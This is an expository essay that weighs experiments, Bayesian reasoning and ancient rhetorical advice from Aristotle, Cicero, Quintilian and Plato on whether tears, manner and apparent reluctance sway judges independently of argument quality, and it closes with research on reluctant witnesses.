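# Whether Emotional Display and Apparent Reluctance Sway Judges Independently of Argument Quality

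## How to tell the effect of manner from the effect of argument

Advocates in trials and debates have long believed that tears, tone of voice and apparent reluctance can win a case that the arguments alone would have lost. Psychologists have tested parts of this belief on mock jurors, who give verdicts on simulated cases for research, and AI researchers have begun to test it on language models that act as judges. The belief is hard to test because speakers who weep tend to differ from calm speakers in what they say as well as in how they say it.

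The simplest test keeps the words the same and changes only the delivery. Suppose an actress plays a woman testifying that her business partner emptied the firm's bank account, and records the same script twice, once in tears and once calmly. A randomly chosen half of a large pool of mock jurors watch the first recording, and the rest watch the second. If the jurors who saw the tears find for the woman more often, the words cannot explain the difference, so something in the delivery must have affected the verdict. Those jurors may still have weighed the evidence carefully and then given the tears some extra weight. The result also wouldn't prove that they made a mistake, since people who really have lost their savings may cry more often than people who are making it up.

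A judge here is anyone or anything that gives the verdict, such as a juror, a court judge, a reader of a debate or a language model. Manner is everything about how someone presents a case that leaves its claims and evidence unchanged, such as voice, facial expression, emotional wording and apparent sincerity. An emotional display is emotion the speaker shows, not emotion the judge feels. Displayed reluctance is any sign that the speaker would rather not be saying something, whatever the speaker's real interest. Argument quality is how well the stated reasons and evidence support the conclusion. Manner has an independent effect when it changes the verdict while the argument stays the same.

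The same words can make different arguments depending on how they are spoken. For example, "I never said he took the money" makes a different claim when the speaker stresses "took" instead of "I". A careful experimenter therefore checks that listeners to both recordings understand the witness to be claiming the same thing.

### Factorial experiments

Two recordings are enough to detect an independent effect of manner, but not to compare its size with the effect of the evidence or to show whether tears help a weak case more than a strong one. To answer those questions, the experimenter needs a second script with weaker evidence, and an actress who performs each script both tearfully and calmly. Psychologists call this a factorial design because it includes every combination of the two factors, manner (tearful or calm) and evidence (strong or weak). The experimenter randomly assigns each juror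 to watch one of the four versions.

In an invented experiment, judges rate their belief in a witness from 0 to 100. The strong script scores 70 when delivered calmly and 74 when delivered tearfully, while the weak script scores 40 and 56. Averaged over both scripts, tears raise belief by 10 points, which is the main effect of manner. Averaged over both deliveries, the strong script scores 24 points higher than the weak one, which is the main effect of argument quality. But tears add only 4 points to the strong script and 16 to the weak one. This difference is an interaction, meaning that the size of one factor's effect depends on the level of the other. Reporting only the main effect of manner would hide it.

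Experimenters use different scales, so they often convert a gap into an effect size, d, which is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation (the typical spread of individual scores). If the standard deviation in the example is 20 points, tears have a d of 0.5. With bell-shaped scores, this means the average juror who saw the tears scores higher than about 69% of the jurors who did not. The figure is 50% at a d of zero, 58% at 0.2 and 79% at 0.8. A small d can still be a real effect, but one that changes few minds.

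### The comprehensive-examination experiment

The classic study using this design to compare the effects of arguments and a cue about the speaker is *Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion* (Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman, 1981). In it, 145 undergraduates at the University of Missouri listened over headphones to a recorded policy statement, supposedly to rate its quality for radio. The statement urged the university to require final-year students to pass a comprehensive examination in their main subject to graduate.

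The researchers varied three things. Half the students heard eight strong arguments, which relied on statistics and other data, such as evidence that these examinations had reversed a decline in test scores elsewhere. The other half heard eight weak arguments of the same total length, which relied on opinion and anecdote, such as a story that a friend of the author had taken such an examination and now held a prestigious academic post. Half the students believed that the statement came from a commission on higher education led by a Princeton professor, and half believed that it came from a class at a local high school. Half heard that the rule might begin the next year, early enough to affect them, and half heard that it might begin in ten years.

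The attitude scores below are standardised, so zero is the average of everyone in the study and a difference of 1 between groups is roughly a d of 1. Another 18 students, who heard no recording, averaged −0.18.

| When the rule would begin, and the arguments for it | Expert source | Inexpert source |
|---|---|---|
| Next year, strong arguments | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Next year, weak arguments | −0.38 | −0.58 |
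| In ten years, strong arguments | 0.40 | −0.12 |
| In ten years, weak arguments | 0.25 | −0.64 |

Argument quality had a main effect of roughly 0.7 and the source one of roughly 0.4, but the size of each effect depended on whether the rule could affect the student. Among students it could affect, better arguments raised scores by about 1.1 on this scale and the expert label by about 0.1. Among students it could not affect, better arguments raised scores by about 0.3 and the label by about 0.7. In this second group, the label had its largest effect on the weak case, raising its score from −0.64 to 0.25. The increase for the strong case was not statistically reliable taken alone.

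Only two of the eight groups ended reliably more favourable than the students who heard nothing, and both had heard strong arguments about a rule that could affect them. Some of the gaps in the table may therefore reflect weak arguments putting listeners off as well as strong ones winning them over.

The experiment is less relevant to emotional display than its fame might suggest, because one man read all the recordings and his manner did not vary. The expert label instead gave listeners information about who was behind the arguments. Like manner, the label left the arguments unchanged, but a Princeton professor's backing is arguably a better reason to believe a claim about universities than a catch in the voice. The experiment provides a method and a hypothesis about when judges rely on cues, but its numerical results do not apply to emotional display.

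Petty and colleagues' results also show a problem with an easier method, which is to ask jurors how sincere or competent a witness seemed and then check whether those ratings correlate with the verdicts. When their students rated how qualified the speaker was, the expert label raised the rating from 5.7 to 6.8 on an 11-point scale, but strong arguments raised it from 4.9 to 7.6. The argument affected impressions of the speaker more than the label did. Similarly, a juror who believes a witness and calls her sincere may be rating her as sincere because her story was convincing.

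Ratings of the argument have the same weakness in reverse. According to PsyPost's *People struggle to separate argument quality from their own political opinions*, a report on research in the journal *Cognition*, people's existing beliefs about an argument affect how they evaluate it. The experimenter therefore has to set both manner and argument in advance, through scripts and random assignment, and cannot infer them afterwards from the judges' reports.

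### Two models of when cues matter

Petty and Cacioppo built their results into a general theory in *The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion* (1986). They use "elaboration" to mean careful thought about information relevant to the issue. People who have both the motivation and the ability to think this carefully take the "central route", and the merits of the arguments largely decide whether they change their minds. People who lack either one take the "peripheral route" and form an opinion from a cue, such as an attractive or expert source, without working through the arguments. The routes are the two ends of a continuum, and cues gradually lose influence as scrutiny rises.

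In Petty and Cacioppo's model, any feature of a message can act in several ways. Tears can work as a cue, a quick reason to side with the person who is crying. They can change how much thought the judge gives to the testimony, by holding or breaking attention, or they can bias that thought in the witness's favour. Tears can also serve as an argument, which Petty and Cacioppo define as any information that helps a person assess the true merits of the matter, and they allow that feelings are sometimes central to those merits. If the dispute is over how badly an injury has affected someone, visible distress is part of the evidence. *Falling vocal intonation signals speaker confidence and conditionally boosts persuasion* (Vaughan-Johnston et al., 2024) reviews studies that found several of these roles for the voice. In some, vocal confidence acted as a cue or biased listeners' thoughts, and in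 others very fast speech interfered with understanding.

*Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing and the Use of Source Versus Message* (Chaiken, 1980) presents a closely related and slightly older model. It distinguishes systematic processing, in which people work through the arguments, from heuristic processing, in which they apply a simple rule learned from experience, such as that experts can usually be believed or that people generally agree with those they like. The peripheral route is a wider category than heuristic processing because it also includes mere association, as when an opinion becomes more attractive because it was presented with food.

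In Chaiken's first experiment, University of Massachusetts students read an interview with an administrator who either praised or insulted undergraduates, then gave either two or six arguments for his position. Students who expected to discuss the topic later changed their opinions more after six arguments, and his likability made no reliable difference. Students who expected to discuss something else changed their opinions more when he was likable, and the number of arguments made no reliable difference. This pattern resembles the Missouri crossover, but the interactions, which test whether the two groups differed from each other, were not significant (p = 0.24 and 0.25, where p is the probability of a pattern at least this strong if there were no true difference). An effect that is significant in one group but not in another is weak evidence that the groups differ. The same caution applies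 to any claim that manner sways one kind of judge but not another.

The second experiment, with 80 students in Toronto, did produce a significant interaction. Students whom the issue would not affect moved more for one argument from a likable speaker than for five from an unlikable one (4.68 points against 2.18). Students whom it would affect showed the reverse pattern, though not reliably. Petty and colleagues objected that the number of arguments is itself a cue, since it can sway a reader who doesn't weigh the arguments, so they kept the number at eight and varied the quality. Chaiken acknowledged another difficulty, which is that readers also found the likable administrator more expert, more sincere and less biased, so nobody can tell which of these impressions caused the effect. An actress's crying will likewise change several impressions of her at once.

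The two models predict, with exceptions, that manner should matter less to jurors than to students filling in a questionnaire. Chaiken named jurors' verdicts as an example of judgments with serious consequences for other people, which should prompt systematic processing. But systematic processing requires ability as well as motivation. A juror who cares a great deal but cannot follow the forensic accounting has to rely on the accountant's manner. Chaiken also suggested that people who are trying hard will rely on the source when the arguments are too thin to settle the matter, as they often are in a trial that sets one person's word against another's.

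### Objections to the models

Critics have first questioned the meaning of "strong" and "weak". Petty and Cacioppo used a pretest to choose their arguments, counting an argument as strong if people who thought about it had mostly favourable thoughts and as weak if they had mostly unfavourable ones. The communication scholar O'Keefe pointed out that this comes close to making the central prediction, that careful readers will prefer strong arguments, true by definition. If they did not, researchers would conclude that the arguments had not been strong or that the readers had not been careful.

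*A Normative And Empirical Approach To Petty And Cacioppo's 'Strong' And 'Weak' Arguments* (2002) reports a test of the actual examination arguments against an independent standard, a checklist of critical questions such as whether another explanation is plausible. Two raters gave favourable answers to about 90% of the questions for the strong arguments and 71% for the weak ones. They gave unfavourable answers to 3% for the strong arguments and 25% for the weak ones. The strong arguments were therefore better, so the charge of circularity does little to undermine the 1981 results themselves.

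In a related criticism, Areni and Lutz (1988), in *The role of argument quality in the elaboration likelihood model*, found that the usual materials mix how probable it is that a policy will bring some result with how desirable that result is. Higher starting salaries, for example, are more attractive than anxious students, whatever the evidence for either. The Dutch researchers in the 2002 study held desirability fixed and weakened only the support. In one version, grades had risen by 34% after the examination was introduced, but the university had replaced all its lectures with tutorials over the same period. The 60 students showed no difference in attitude between the sound and the flawed arguments, even when the examination was coming to their own university. With 15 students in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect, but it is harder to explain away the fact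 that only 2 of the 302 thoughts the students wrote down mentioned the planted flaws. It seems that people can pay close attention to an argument without noticing what is wrong with it. When an experimenter finds that evidence hardly moved the jurors, they may have missed its flaws, rather than been distracted from the evidence by manner.

The large replication attempts concern a related experiment, in which readers differ in "need for cognition", their taste for effortful thinking, instead of in personal stake. *Many Labs 3* (Ebersole, Atherton and colleagues, 2016) ran it with 2,365 participants. Strong arguments beat weak ones but the predicted interaction did not reliably appear, according to the excerpt in FORRT's *Effects of need for cognition on message evaluation, recall, and persuasion*, an entry in an atlas of replications. Defenders of the model revised the procedure, and *Observe,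 Hypothesize, Test, Repeat* (Ebersole, Alaei and colleagues, 2017) tested the revised version on 1,219 people at nine sites. The interaction appeared, but it was much smaller than the defenders had reported. The finding that people respond to better arguments looks secure. How strongly that response depends on the person or the occasion is much less certain, and one experiment with 145 students cannot settle it.

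Madsen and Wong (2023), in *Comparing predictions from the Elaboration Likelihood Model and a Bayesian model*, dispute the idea of a trade-off between argument and cue. Their 260 participants read about a woman choosing a purchase, such as headphones, and a man who recommended one of the options, and then judged how likely she was to buy it. In one condition the woman was knowledgeable and had much at stake; in the other she had little knowledge and little at stake. Reliable sources and strong arguments raised the estimates in both conditions, and the source had the larger effect. From an assumed starting point of 50%, a reliable man raised the average estimate by 26 percentage points and an unreliable one lowered it by 17, while strong arguments raised it by 11 and weak ones lowered it by 1.

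The study counts against any version of the model in which people use only one kind of information at a time, but Petty and Cacioppo claim only that cues become relatively less important as scrutiny rises. A more serious limitation is that the experimenters varied how carefully a fictional shopper thought, not how carefully the participants did, and Madsen and Wong concede that this may not be an ideal manipulation. They also described the source's reliability in two statements and the argument's quality in one, which may have inflated the source's effect relative to the argument's. Judges probably use both kinds of information most of the time, in proportions that shift with effort, though nobody has established by how much.

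### Whether manner should count

All of these experiments test whether manner affects verdicts. Random assignment cannot show whether it should, because that depends on how well a display tracks the truth outside the laboratory. The dual-process vocabulary makes the two questions easy to confuse, because "peripheral" sounds like "irrelevant". Yet Petty and Cacioppo classify as peripheral the inference that a speaker who argues against his own interest is credible, and that inference can be sound. The Bayesian approach that Madsen and Wong favour includes the reliability of a source in the calculation from the start.

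The calculation rests on Bayes' theorem, which gives the probability of a claim h after some evidence e:

p(h|e) = p(h) × p(e|h) / [p(h) × p(e|h) + p(not h) × p(e|not h)]

Here p(h) is the probability of the claim before the evidence, p(e|h) is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, and p(e|not h) is the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. The likelihood ratio is p(e|h) divided by p(e|not h), or how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. A shorter form of the theorem is that the odds of the claim after the evidence equal the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio.

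Suppose, with invented figures, that 60% of people who make a true claim of a certain kind show distress as they testify, and that 50% of people who make a false one do too. Of 200 such claims, half of them true, 60 true ones and 50 false ones come with distress. A judge who began at even odds should therefore move to a belief of about 55% (60 out of 110) that a distressed speaker is telling the truth. Distress is only 1.2 times as common with true claims as with false ones, but a judge who treats it as 3 times as common will move to 75%. She is right to give the distress some weight, but she has moved 25 percentage points when the evidence supports about 5.

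Calm is also evidence, since in the same example 40% of true claimants and 50% of false ones stay composed. That is a ratio of 0.8, so a judge who starts at even odds should drop to about 44% after seeing a calm claimant. Faultless judges who watched the two recordings of the business partner's testimony would therefore end about 10 points apart. An experimenter who found a 10-point gap would have found an independent effect of manner but no error in the judges' reasoning.

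Verdicts complicate this further because they reduce degrees of belief to a yes or a no. If the rule is "more likely than not", a 10-point difference in belief is enough for every one of those faultless judges to find for the tearful witness and against the calm one. If the rule demands 90% certainty, none of them finds for her whether she cries or stays calm, and neither does the judge who overrates tears and stops at 75%. The share of verdicts that flip depends heavily on how close the case was to the threshold, so it is a poor guide to whether anyone gave manner too much weight. Determining that requires the judges' degrees of belief and the true likelihood ratio.

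The true ratio is harder to get. It has to come from evidence about real speakers, such as research on how accurately people detect lies from behaviour or how often genuine complainants show distress. It also has to be the ratio among people who give the same account. A judge who has already credited a witness for a vivid and painful story counts the same thing twice by adding more for the pain in her voice. The ratio can also change. If people with false claims learn that tears work, and 60% of them now cry, the ratio in the example falls to 1 and tears should carry no weight.

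## Advice to ancient advocates on emotion, character and feigned reluctance

Greek and Roman teachers of oratory trained speakers to produce tears and other displays. They also left early, detailed accounts of why such displays should work, based on their own trials, other people's stories and much theory. Athenian litigants usually spoke for themselves before a jury of several hundred citizens. In Rome an advocate often spoke for the litigant, so the man in tears might have no first-hand knowledge of the events.

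### Aristotle's three means of persuasion

In *On Rhetoric*, from the fourth century BC, Aristotle distinguishes three means of persuasion that a speaker creates: the trustworthy character the speaker presents (ethos), the emotion the speech arouses in the audience (pathos) and the argument (logos). He puts witnesses, contracts and other direct evidence in a separate category because the speaker uses them but does not invent them. Pathos differs from emotional display, since a lawyer can make jurors weep by calmly describing an orphan's first winter alone, and can also weep himself without moving them.

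Ethos in this sense has to come from the speech, not from a reputation the speaker already had. The Princeton professor's backing in the Missouri experiment would not count. George Kennedy, who translated the work, considers this a limitation because audiences also respond to authority they already recognise. He suggests that Aristotle overlooked such authority because speakers in Athenian courts and assemblies were often little known. Ethos also depends on more than manner. Book II names good sense, virtue and goodwill as the qualities that earn trust (2.1), and a speaker shows good sense largely by reasoning well.

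Aristotle opens the *Rhetoric* by complaining that earlier handbooks concentrated on arousing prejudice, pity and anger, which he says have nothing to do with the facts and are merely personal appeals to the judge (1.1). He compares working on a judge's feelings to warping a carpenter's rule before using it. Yet in Book II he argues that proof is not enough because hearers have to reach a decision, and he devotes ten chapters to anger, pity, envy and other emotions. Lauritzen's *Persuading Through Pity and Fear* describes this puzzle as a clash between a moralising attack on the misuse of rhetoric and a pragmatic, seemingly amoral manual.

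Some scholars reply that the first chapter condemns only outbursts of emotion, not the reasoned use of psychology. Kennedy finds this unsatisfactory and prefers the scholar Sprute's proposal that the first chapter describes speaking in an ideal state whose laws forbid straying from the subject, while the second starts again with the courts as they were. On this reading, Aristotle accepts that emotional appeals work but wishes the law prevented them.

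Aristotle's account of anger makes emotion harder to separate from argument. As *The Emotions' Impact On Audience Judgments And Decision-Making In Aristotle's Rhetoric* (2010) points out, he defines anger partly by the judgement that a slight was unjustified. To make jurors angry at a man for emptying his partner's bank account, a speaker has to convince them that he did it and had no right to, but they can pity his small children without concluding either. An experiment that combined appeals to anger and pity as "emotional appeals" would be testing an argument together with a distraction.

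Aristotle discusses delivery only briefly, in *Rhetoric* 3.1. He treats it mainly as managing the volume, pitch and rhythm of the voice to suit each emotion. He concedes that it wins contests, but he considers the subject rather vulgar and blames its power on the defects of audiences. He thinks that, in strict justice, speakers should rely on the facts alone.

### Cicero on seeming unwilling

In *De Oratore Book 2*, Cicero gives much of his practical advice through Marcus Antonius, a leading advocate of the previous generation. Cicero wrote the book as an imagined conversation in 55 BC, about forty years after the trials Antonius describes. Antonius holds that people decide far more often from love, hatred, hope or fear than from truth or law (2.178). In his view, the speaker therefore needs the jurors to like him, and then to feel so strongly that impulse outweighs reflection.

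The advice about reluctance concerns the first of these aims. Antonius recommends a soft voice, a modest expression and a mild way of speaking, so that an advocate who attacks someone harshly "may seem to do so unwillingly and from compulsion" (2.182). He also wants the speaker to appear generous, gentle and free from greed, and to attribute the opposite qualities to his opponents. He says this gentle style suits cases where the speaker cannot easily inflame the judge (2.183).

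Antonius presents reluctance as a way to win goodwill. Jurors might also infer that a man who accuses someone against his own inclination must have strong grounds, an inference that experiments on reluctant witnesses have tested more directly. If reluctance persuades only by winning goodwill, a likable accuser should do just as well when he is obviously happy to accuse, but if jurors are drawing an inference about his grounds, his eagerness should make him less persuasive even though they like him.

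Cicero comes closest to claiming an effect independent of argument quality when Antonius says that a good portrait of the client's character often counts for more than the merits of the case (2.184). But describing a client as honest, religious and patient under injury makes claims about him that might be relevant. Antonius also says that a speaker can embellish real virtues more easily than he can invent them.

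Antonius illustrates the more violent style with his defence of Manius Aquilius, a former consul and general on trial for extortion (2.194–196). At the end of the speech he brought forward the old man in mourning clothes, tore open his tunic and showed the jurors his battle scars. Gaius Marius, the most famous general in Rome and once Aquilius's fellow consul, sat nearby in tears. Antonius wept too, and repeatedly called on Marius to protect his colleague. The jurors acquitted Aquilius, and Antonius insists that his own grief was real and that without it the performance would have earned ridicule instead of pity.

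Antonius combined the gentle style with the violent one when he defended Gaius Norbanus (2.197–203). Norbanus, who had once served under him as a quaestor (a junior official), was charged with treason over a riot in which the crowd threw stones, hit a leading senator and drove two officials from a temple. Sulpicius, the prosecutor, recalls that Antonius began timidly, speaking slowly and with hesitation, and seemed to ask only that the court excuse him for standing by his own quaestor. Before most listeners suspected what he was doing, he was arguing that the crowd's anger had been justified. He then turned the jurors against Caepio, the general whose lost army had provoked that anger, and passed quickly over the legal question of what counted as treason.

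The hesitant opening may have worked by lowering the listeners' guard rather than by making them like the speaker. The hesitation may also have been partly genuine. Antonius, a former censor (one of Rome's most senior magistrates), had reason to feel awkward defending a rioter before a respectable crowd. He boasts that he won more by exciting passions than by informing minds, but by his own account he also made a real argument, that earlier unrest had rid Rome of its kings and given its people the right of appeal.

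### Quintilian on felt emotion and delivery

Quintilian's *Institutio Oratoria*, a course for speakers from the late first century AD, has a more developed theory of how emotion affects a judge. Quintilian argues that proofs may lead judges to think one side's case is better, but emotion makes them wish it to be better, and "what they wish, they will also believe" (6.2). He compares such judges to lovers, who cannot assess the beauty of the person they love. In Petty and Cacioppo's terms, emotion here biases thought about the evidence rather than acting as a quick cue. He says openly that the orator's special task begins when he has to lead the judges' minds away from the truth, and that eloquence can stir emotions stronger than the facts would suggest (6.2.24).

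Quintilian argues that a speaker must feel an emotion himself before he can stir it in a judge, and he explains how to do so (6.2.26–36). A lawyer prosecuting a murder should picture the killer bursting from hiding, the victim begging or turning to run, the blow, the blood and the last groan. These images produce real emotion in the speaker, who then describes the scene so vividly that the judges seem to see it too. To arouse pity, he should persuade himself that the client's misfortunes are his own. Quintilian reports that this method often brought him to tears and made him turn pale, and he credits it with some of his reputation.

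He also describes how such appeals fail. He warns that there is "no halfway house" between tears and laughter, so a weak speaker should leave the pathos to the judges' imagination (6.1). One advocate answered an opponent's crying child by telling someone to give the boy some bread. Another threw dice among the children his opponent had brought in, and they scrambled for them. Quintilian disapproved of the dice because the children's failure to understand their danger might itself have aroused pity.

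In his chapter on delivery (11.3), Quintilian makes the boldest of the ancient claims, that a mediocre speech delivered with full power will impress an audience more than the best speech delivered without it. He cites the Athenian orator Demosthenes, who supposedly ranked delivery first, second and third when asked what mattered most in oratory. But he says a feeble voice weakens only the proofs "devised by the orator himself", which excludes documents and witnesses.

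He supports the claim with two comparisons that resemble experiments. Actors win applause for plays that nobody wants to read, and the written speeches of Hortensius, a leading Roman advocate, fall well short of his reputation as a speaker. Both compare roughly the same words with and without delivery. But Hortensius's readers had not heard him speak, his text may not match what he said, and neither comparison shows an effect on verdicts. Experiments on voice have since made this kind of comparison with identical scripts.

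### Socrates declines to beg

Plato's *Apology* is a literary version of the speech Socrates made at his trial for impiety and corrupting the young in 399 BC. Socrates asks the jurors to disregard his way of speaking and consider only whether what he says is just (17d–18a). He mentions that he has three sons, two of them still children, but refuses to bring them into court to arouse pity (34c–d), although mentioning them might also move the jurors.

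Socrates gives two reasons for refusing to beg. Begging would disgrace him and the city, and it would invite the jurors to break their oath to judge by the laws rather than hand out favours (35c). He says a defendant should inform and convince them instead. He argues that emotional display should not count, but he never denies that it works. After the verdict he says he lost because he would not wail and lament as other defendants did (38d–e). He also notes that thirty votes cast the other way would have acquitted him (36a). If the jury numbered about 500, as historians usually suppose, he would have needed to sway only about 6% of the jurors by weeping.

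His explanation is plausible, but his defence was unusual in other ways. He had also told the jurors that the oracle at Delphi declared no one wiser than he was, and some of them may have voted against him because they thought him arrogant. Nearly every defendant wept, so his calm would have stood out. Plato has him suggest that jurors who had wept and begged at their own trials might resent his refusal to do the same and vote in anger (34c–d).

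Roman advocates could turn calm against a speaker too. Christopher Craig, in *Cicero's Sincerity* (2017), cites Cicero's attack on Marcus Calidius, who claimed that the man he was prosecuting had tried to poison him. Calidius spoke without slapping his thigh or stamping his foot, and Cicero, for the defence, asked whether Calidius would present the case that way if he were not making it up (*Brutus* 278). Yet Cicero admits in the same work that Calidius generally lacked the power to stir an audience. Jurors could therefore learn something from his calm only by comparing it with how he usually spoke, rather than with how they imagined a poisoner's victim would behave.

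### Feeling an emotion and feigning reluctance

Antonius tells advocates to seem unwilling, and a few pages later swears that he never tried to arouse grief, pity or hatred in a court without feeling it himself (2.189). The two passages do not strictly contradict each other, because his general rule is only that the orator must *appear* to feel the emotion. Real feeling is his own practice, and he says it comes easily because the words of a moving speech affect the speaker more than any listener (2.191).

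Cicero did not settle on one answer. In other passages that Craig collects, Cicero has the orator Crassus say that reality beats imitation but that raw emotion is often too confused to come across clearly, so a speaker needs art to bring out its visible signs (*De Oratore* 3.215). In the *Tusculan Disputations*, a philosophical work that criticises anger, he writes that an orator should never become angry but may properly pretend to be (4.55).

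Quintilian's method can turn a feigned emotion into a felt one, but it does less to make a show of reluctance honest. Suppose an advocate eagerly takes on a prosecution, then pictures the defendant's ruined family until accusing him feels painful. His discomfort is now real, but the jurors will wrongly take it as a sign that he never wanted to accuse the man and that the evidence forced him to.

Feigned reluctance is probably also safer for the speaker than feigned grief. A soft voice and a modest look are easier to fake than tears, and if they fail to convey reluctance, they may still pass for good manners. An advocate can also combine reluctance with real anger by letting the jurors see him hold the anger back. Cicero has Antonius praise a similar mixture, in which the speaker's humanity softens the harshness of his attack (2.212).

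### Testable predictions

None of these authors tested their explanations, but the explanations are specific enough that an experiment could show them to be wrong. In each prediction below, the experimenter keeps the script the same except where noted in the table.

| Proposed mechanism | What an experimenter should find |
|---|---|
| Trust arises from the speech itself (Aristotle) | Signs of goodwill increase belief in a speaker whom the judges know nothing about |
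| Apparent unwillingness wins goodwill (Cicero) | Judges like a reluctant accuser more than an eager one and side with him more often |
| The speaker's emotion spreads to the judge (Cicero and Quintilian) | Tears affect verdicts mainly when the judges become sad themselves |
| Real feeling is more convincing than imitation (Quintilian) | Speakers who first imagine the scene persuade more judges than speakers told only to act upset |
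| Emotion makes judges wish a case to be true (Quintilian) | Judges who feel pity rate the same evidence as stronger, and do not simply show mercy |
| Delivery outweighs content (Quintilian) | A mediocre script delivered well beats a better script delivered flatly |
| Jurors expect defendants to beg (Plato) | Calm hurts a defendant most where judges are used to seeing tears |

Testing the prediction about delivery requires a factorial experiment, and the result will depend on the scripts. In the earlier invented example, the strong script delivered calmly still beat the weak one delivered in tears, which would count against Quintilian. If the two scripts were nearly equal in quality, the result would easily favor him. A fair test has to use differences in evidence and delivery as large as those in real trials.

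His warning about laughter creates a different problem for experimenters. If a tearful plea raises belief by 20 points in half the judges and lowers it by 20 in the other half, who find it ridiculous, the average effect is zero. An experimenter who reported only the average would wrongly conclude that tears do nothing, when the spread of the scores would show that they have an effect.

### Famous acquittals as evidence

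The trial of Aquilius cannot show that tears or scars saved him, because the jurors saw the scars, the mourning clothes, Antonius's tears and Marius's tears together, after hearing evidence that the story leaves out. Besides stirring emotion, the scars proved that Aquilius had fought bravely, which has little bearing on extortion but might make a juror want to spare him. The jurors in the trial of Norbanus were knights, a class that already hated Caepio for trying to reduce its role in the courts, so they might have acquitted Norbanus even after a much less stirring speech.

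Even a long list of such acquittals would be weak evidence that tears sway judges. Suppose, with invented figures, that 100 advocates with weak cases end in tears and 100 end calmly, and that courts acquit 30 defendants in each group. Tears made no difference, but they still left 30 stories of a tearful speech followed by an unlikely acquittal. People repeat those stories and forget the 70 tearful defeats. The narrators also had a stake in showing that the techniques worked, since Antonius was describing his own victories and Quintilian taught the techniques he praised.

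A complete record of Roman verdicts could mislead in the opposite direction. According to Quintilian, the better case usually has more arguments on its side, and an orator's emotional power matters most when he must use force to move the judges. If advocates followed his advice and saved their strongest displays for weak cases, they could lose more often with tearful speeches than with calm ones, even if tears helped every time.

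## Witnesses who speak against their own interest

Cicero's Antonius told advocates to seem unwilling to accuse, and so to imitate a reluctance that can be good evidence when it is real. People rarely volunteer information that will make them lose money or their job. When someone does, the most likely reason is often that the information is true.

Suppose the woman whose partner emptied the firm's bank account calls the firm's accountant as a witness. He testifies that the partner took the money and admits that he approved the transfers himself, for which he could lose his licence. This is reluctant testimony, meaning testimony against the witness's own interest or allegiance, even if he gives it briskly and with a smile. An accountant whom the woman has secretly promised a share of the recovered money can still sigh, pause and lower his eyes to appear reluctant. A shy witness with nothing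 at stake may appear reluctant without trying to.

Jurors infer that testimony is reluctant from what they know about the witness's position, but they judge displayed reluctance by his manner. Nearly all the relevant experiments vary the witness's position.

### Reluctant, biased and objective sources

Writers on argumentation have praised reluctant testimony, while persuasion theorists have preferred unbiased sources, who have no stake in the matter. In two experiments published in 1967 as *The Credibility of Reluctant Testimony*, Arnold and McCroskey compared both with biased sources, who say what suits their own interests. Participants rated unbiased sources the most credible, followed by reluctant sources and then biased ones.

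Benoit and Kennedy (1999) measured persuasion as well as credibility. They took an example from the first presidential debate of 1996, in which Bill Clinton attacked Bob Dole's proposed tax cut by citing Senator D'Amato. D'Amato was co-chairing Dole's campaign and leading a Senate investigation into the Clintons' property dealings, so nobody would have expected him to help Clinton. In the experiment, reluctant and objective sources were both more persuasive than biased sources, and the difference between the two was not significant. Participants trusted the biased sources less and had more unfavourable thoughts and fewer favourable ones in response to them.

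The biased source did worst in both studies. The objective source did significantly better than the reluctant one in only one of them, though the other experiment may have been too small to detect a difference. Neither study supports the idea that reluctant testimony is the best kind. On this evidence, a lawyer who could call either the accountant or a bank clerk with no stake in the dispute would have no reason to prefer the accountant.

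The penalty for bias does not always appear either. *Generality of the causal inference mediation of opinion change* (Wood, 1978) reviews about a dozen studies of speakers who take expected or unexpected positions. Those who took unexpected positions generally seemed more honest and impartial, and persuaded more people. But in a 1968 experiment by Koeske and Crano, a speaker who said what people expected lost only a little credibility and persuaded people as well as a speaker they had no expectations about. Wood suggests some experimenters may have failed to create the expectations they intended, since few checked.

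### Why an unexpected position raises trust

Walster, Aronson and Abrahams published one of the earliest experiments on this effect in 1966. Eagly, Wood and Chaiken (1978) gave the most detailed early explanation. In their experiment, as Wood describes it, participants read about a small town in the American West where the main employer was polluting a river. The company could overhaul its waste disposal at once and risk financial trouble, or change gradually and risk ruining the river for good. A lawyer running for mayor gave a speech in favour of the environment.

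The researchers varied whether participants thought the lawyer had worked with industrial or environmental interests, and whether they thought he was speaking to company workers or to a crowd of environmentalists and people whose businesses depended on tourism. His background could suggest a "knowledge bias", meaning that he saw the facts one-sidedly. His audience could suggest a "reporting bias", meaning that he was hiding his real views to please them.

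Both suspicions made him less persuasive. Participants thought him sincere but mistaken about the facts when his position matched his background, and insincere when it matched his audience's wishes. He persuaded more people when his position went against whichever pressure they knew about.

Wood connects these results to two principles from the psychologist Harold Kelley. Under the discounting principle, people who see another plausible cause for a statement become less confident that the speaker made it because it was true. Under the augmentation principle, they become more confident of this when the speaker made the statement despite known pressure not to. Participants who heard the lawyer defend the river to company workers could not explain his speech as an attempt to win their votes, so the facts about the river seemed a better explanation.

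The distinction between the two biases limits how much seeming reluctant could help a speaker. A sigh is mainly evidence of whether he is saying what he thinks, and does little to show that he knows the facts. Eagly and her colleagues found that a speaker could seem sincere and still be unpersuasive. The accountant's admission can help show both that he is sincere and that he knows the facts, because he has a motive to stay silent and a motive to remember the transfers in a way that clears him.

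Speaking against the interest of one's group may not have the same effect as speaking against one's own. Petty, Fleming and colleagues (2001), in *Individual Versus Group Interest Violation*, tested this on 66 white students at Ohio State University, none of them children of its graduates. Each read the opening paragraph of an essay about who should receive a scholarship. The writer, "Bill Johnston", was a Black student whose parents had not attended his university. In two versions, only one student could win, and he argued either for himself or for another finalist. In the other two, only one group could win, and he argued either for minority students or for the children of alumni. The paragraph gave no reasons for his choice, so the quality of his arguments could not affect the ratings.

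Students trusted Johnston more when he recommended his rival than when he recommended himself. They were surprised when he preferred the children of alumni to minority students, but they did not trust him more for it. Petty and colleagues explain that someone who acts against his own interest looks selfless, while someone who acts against his group's interest can look either fair or disloyal.

This is a small study with one unusual scenario. White students may have reacted in a particular way to a Black writer who argued against help for minority students. In the individual versions, Johnston also called himself the "most deserving" finalist when he argued for himself, so some of the difference in trust may come from a dislike of boasting. Still, the result is reason for caution about witnesses like D'Amato, whose testimony more obviously goes against a political ally than against himself.

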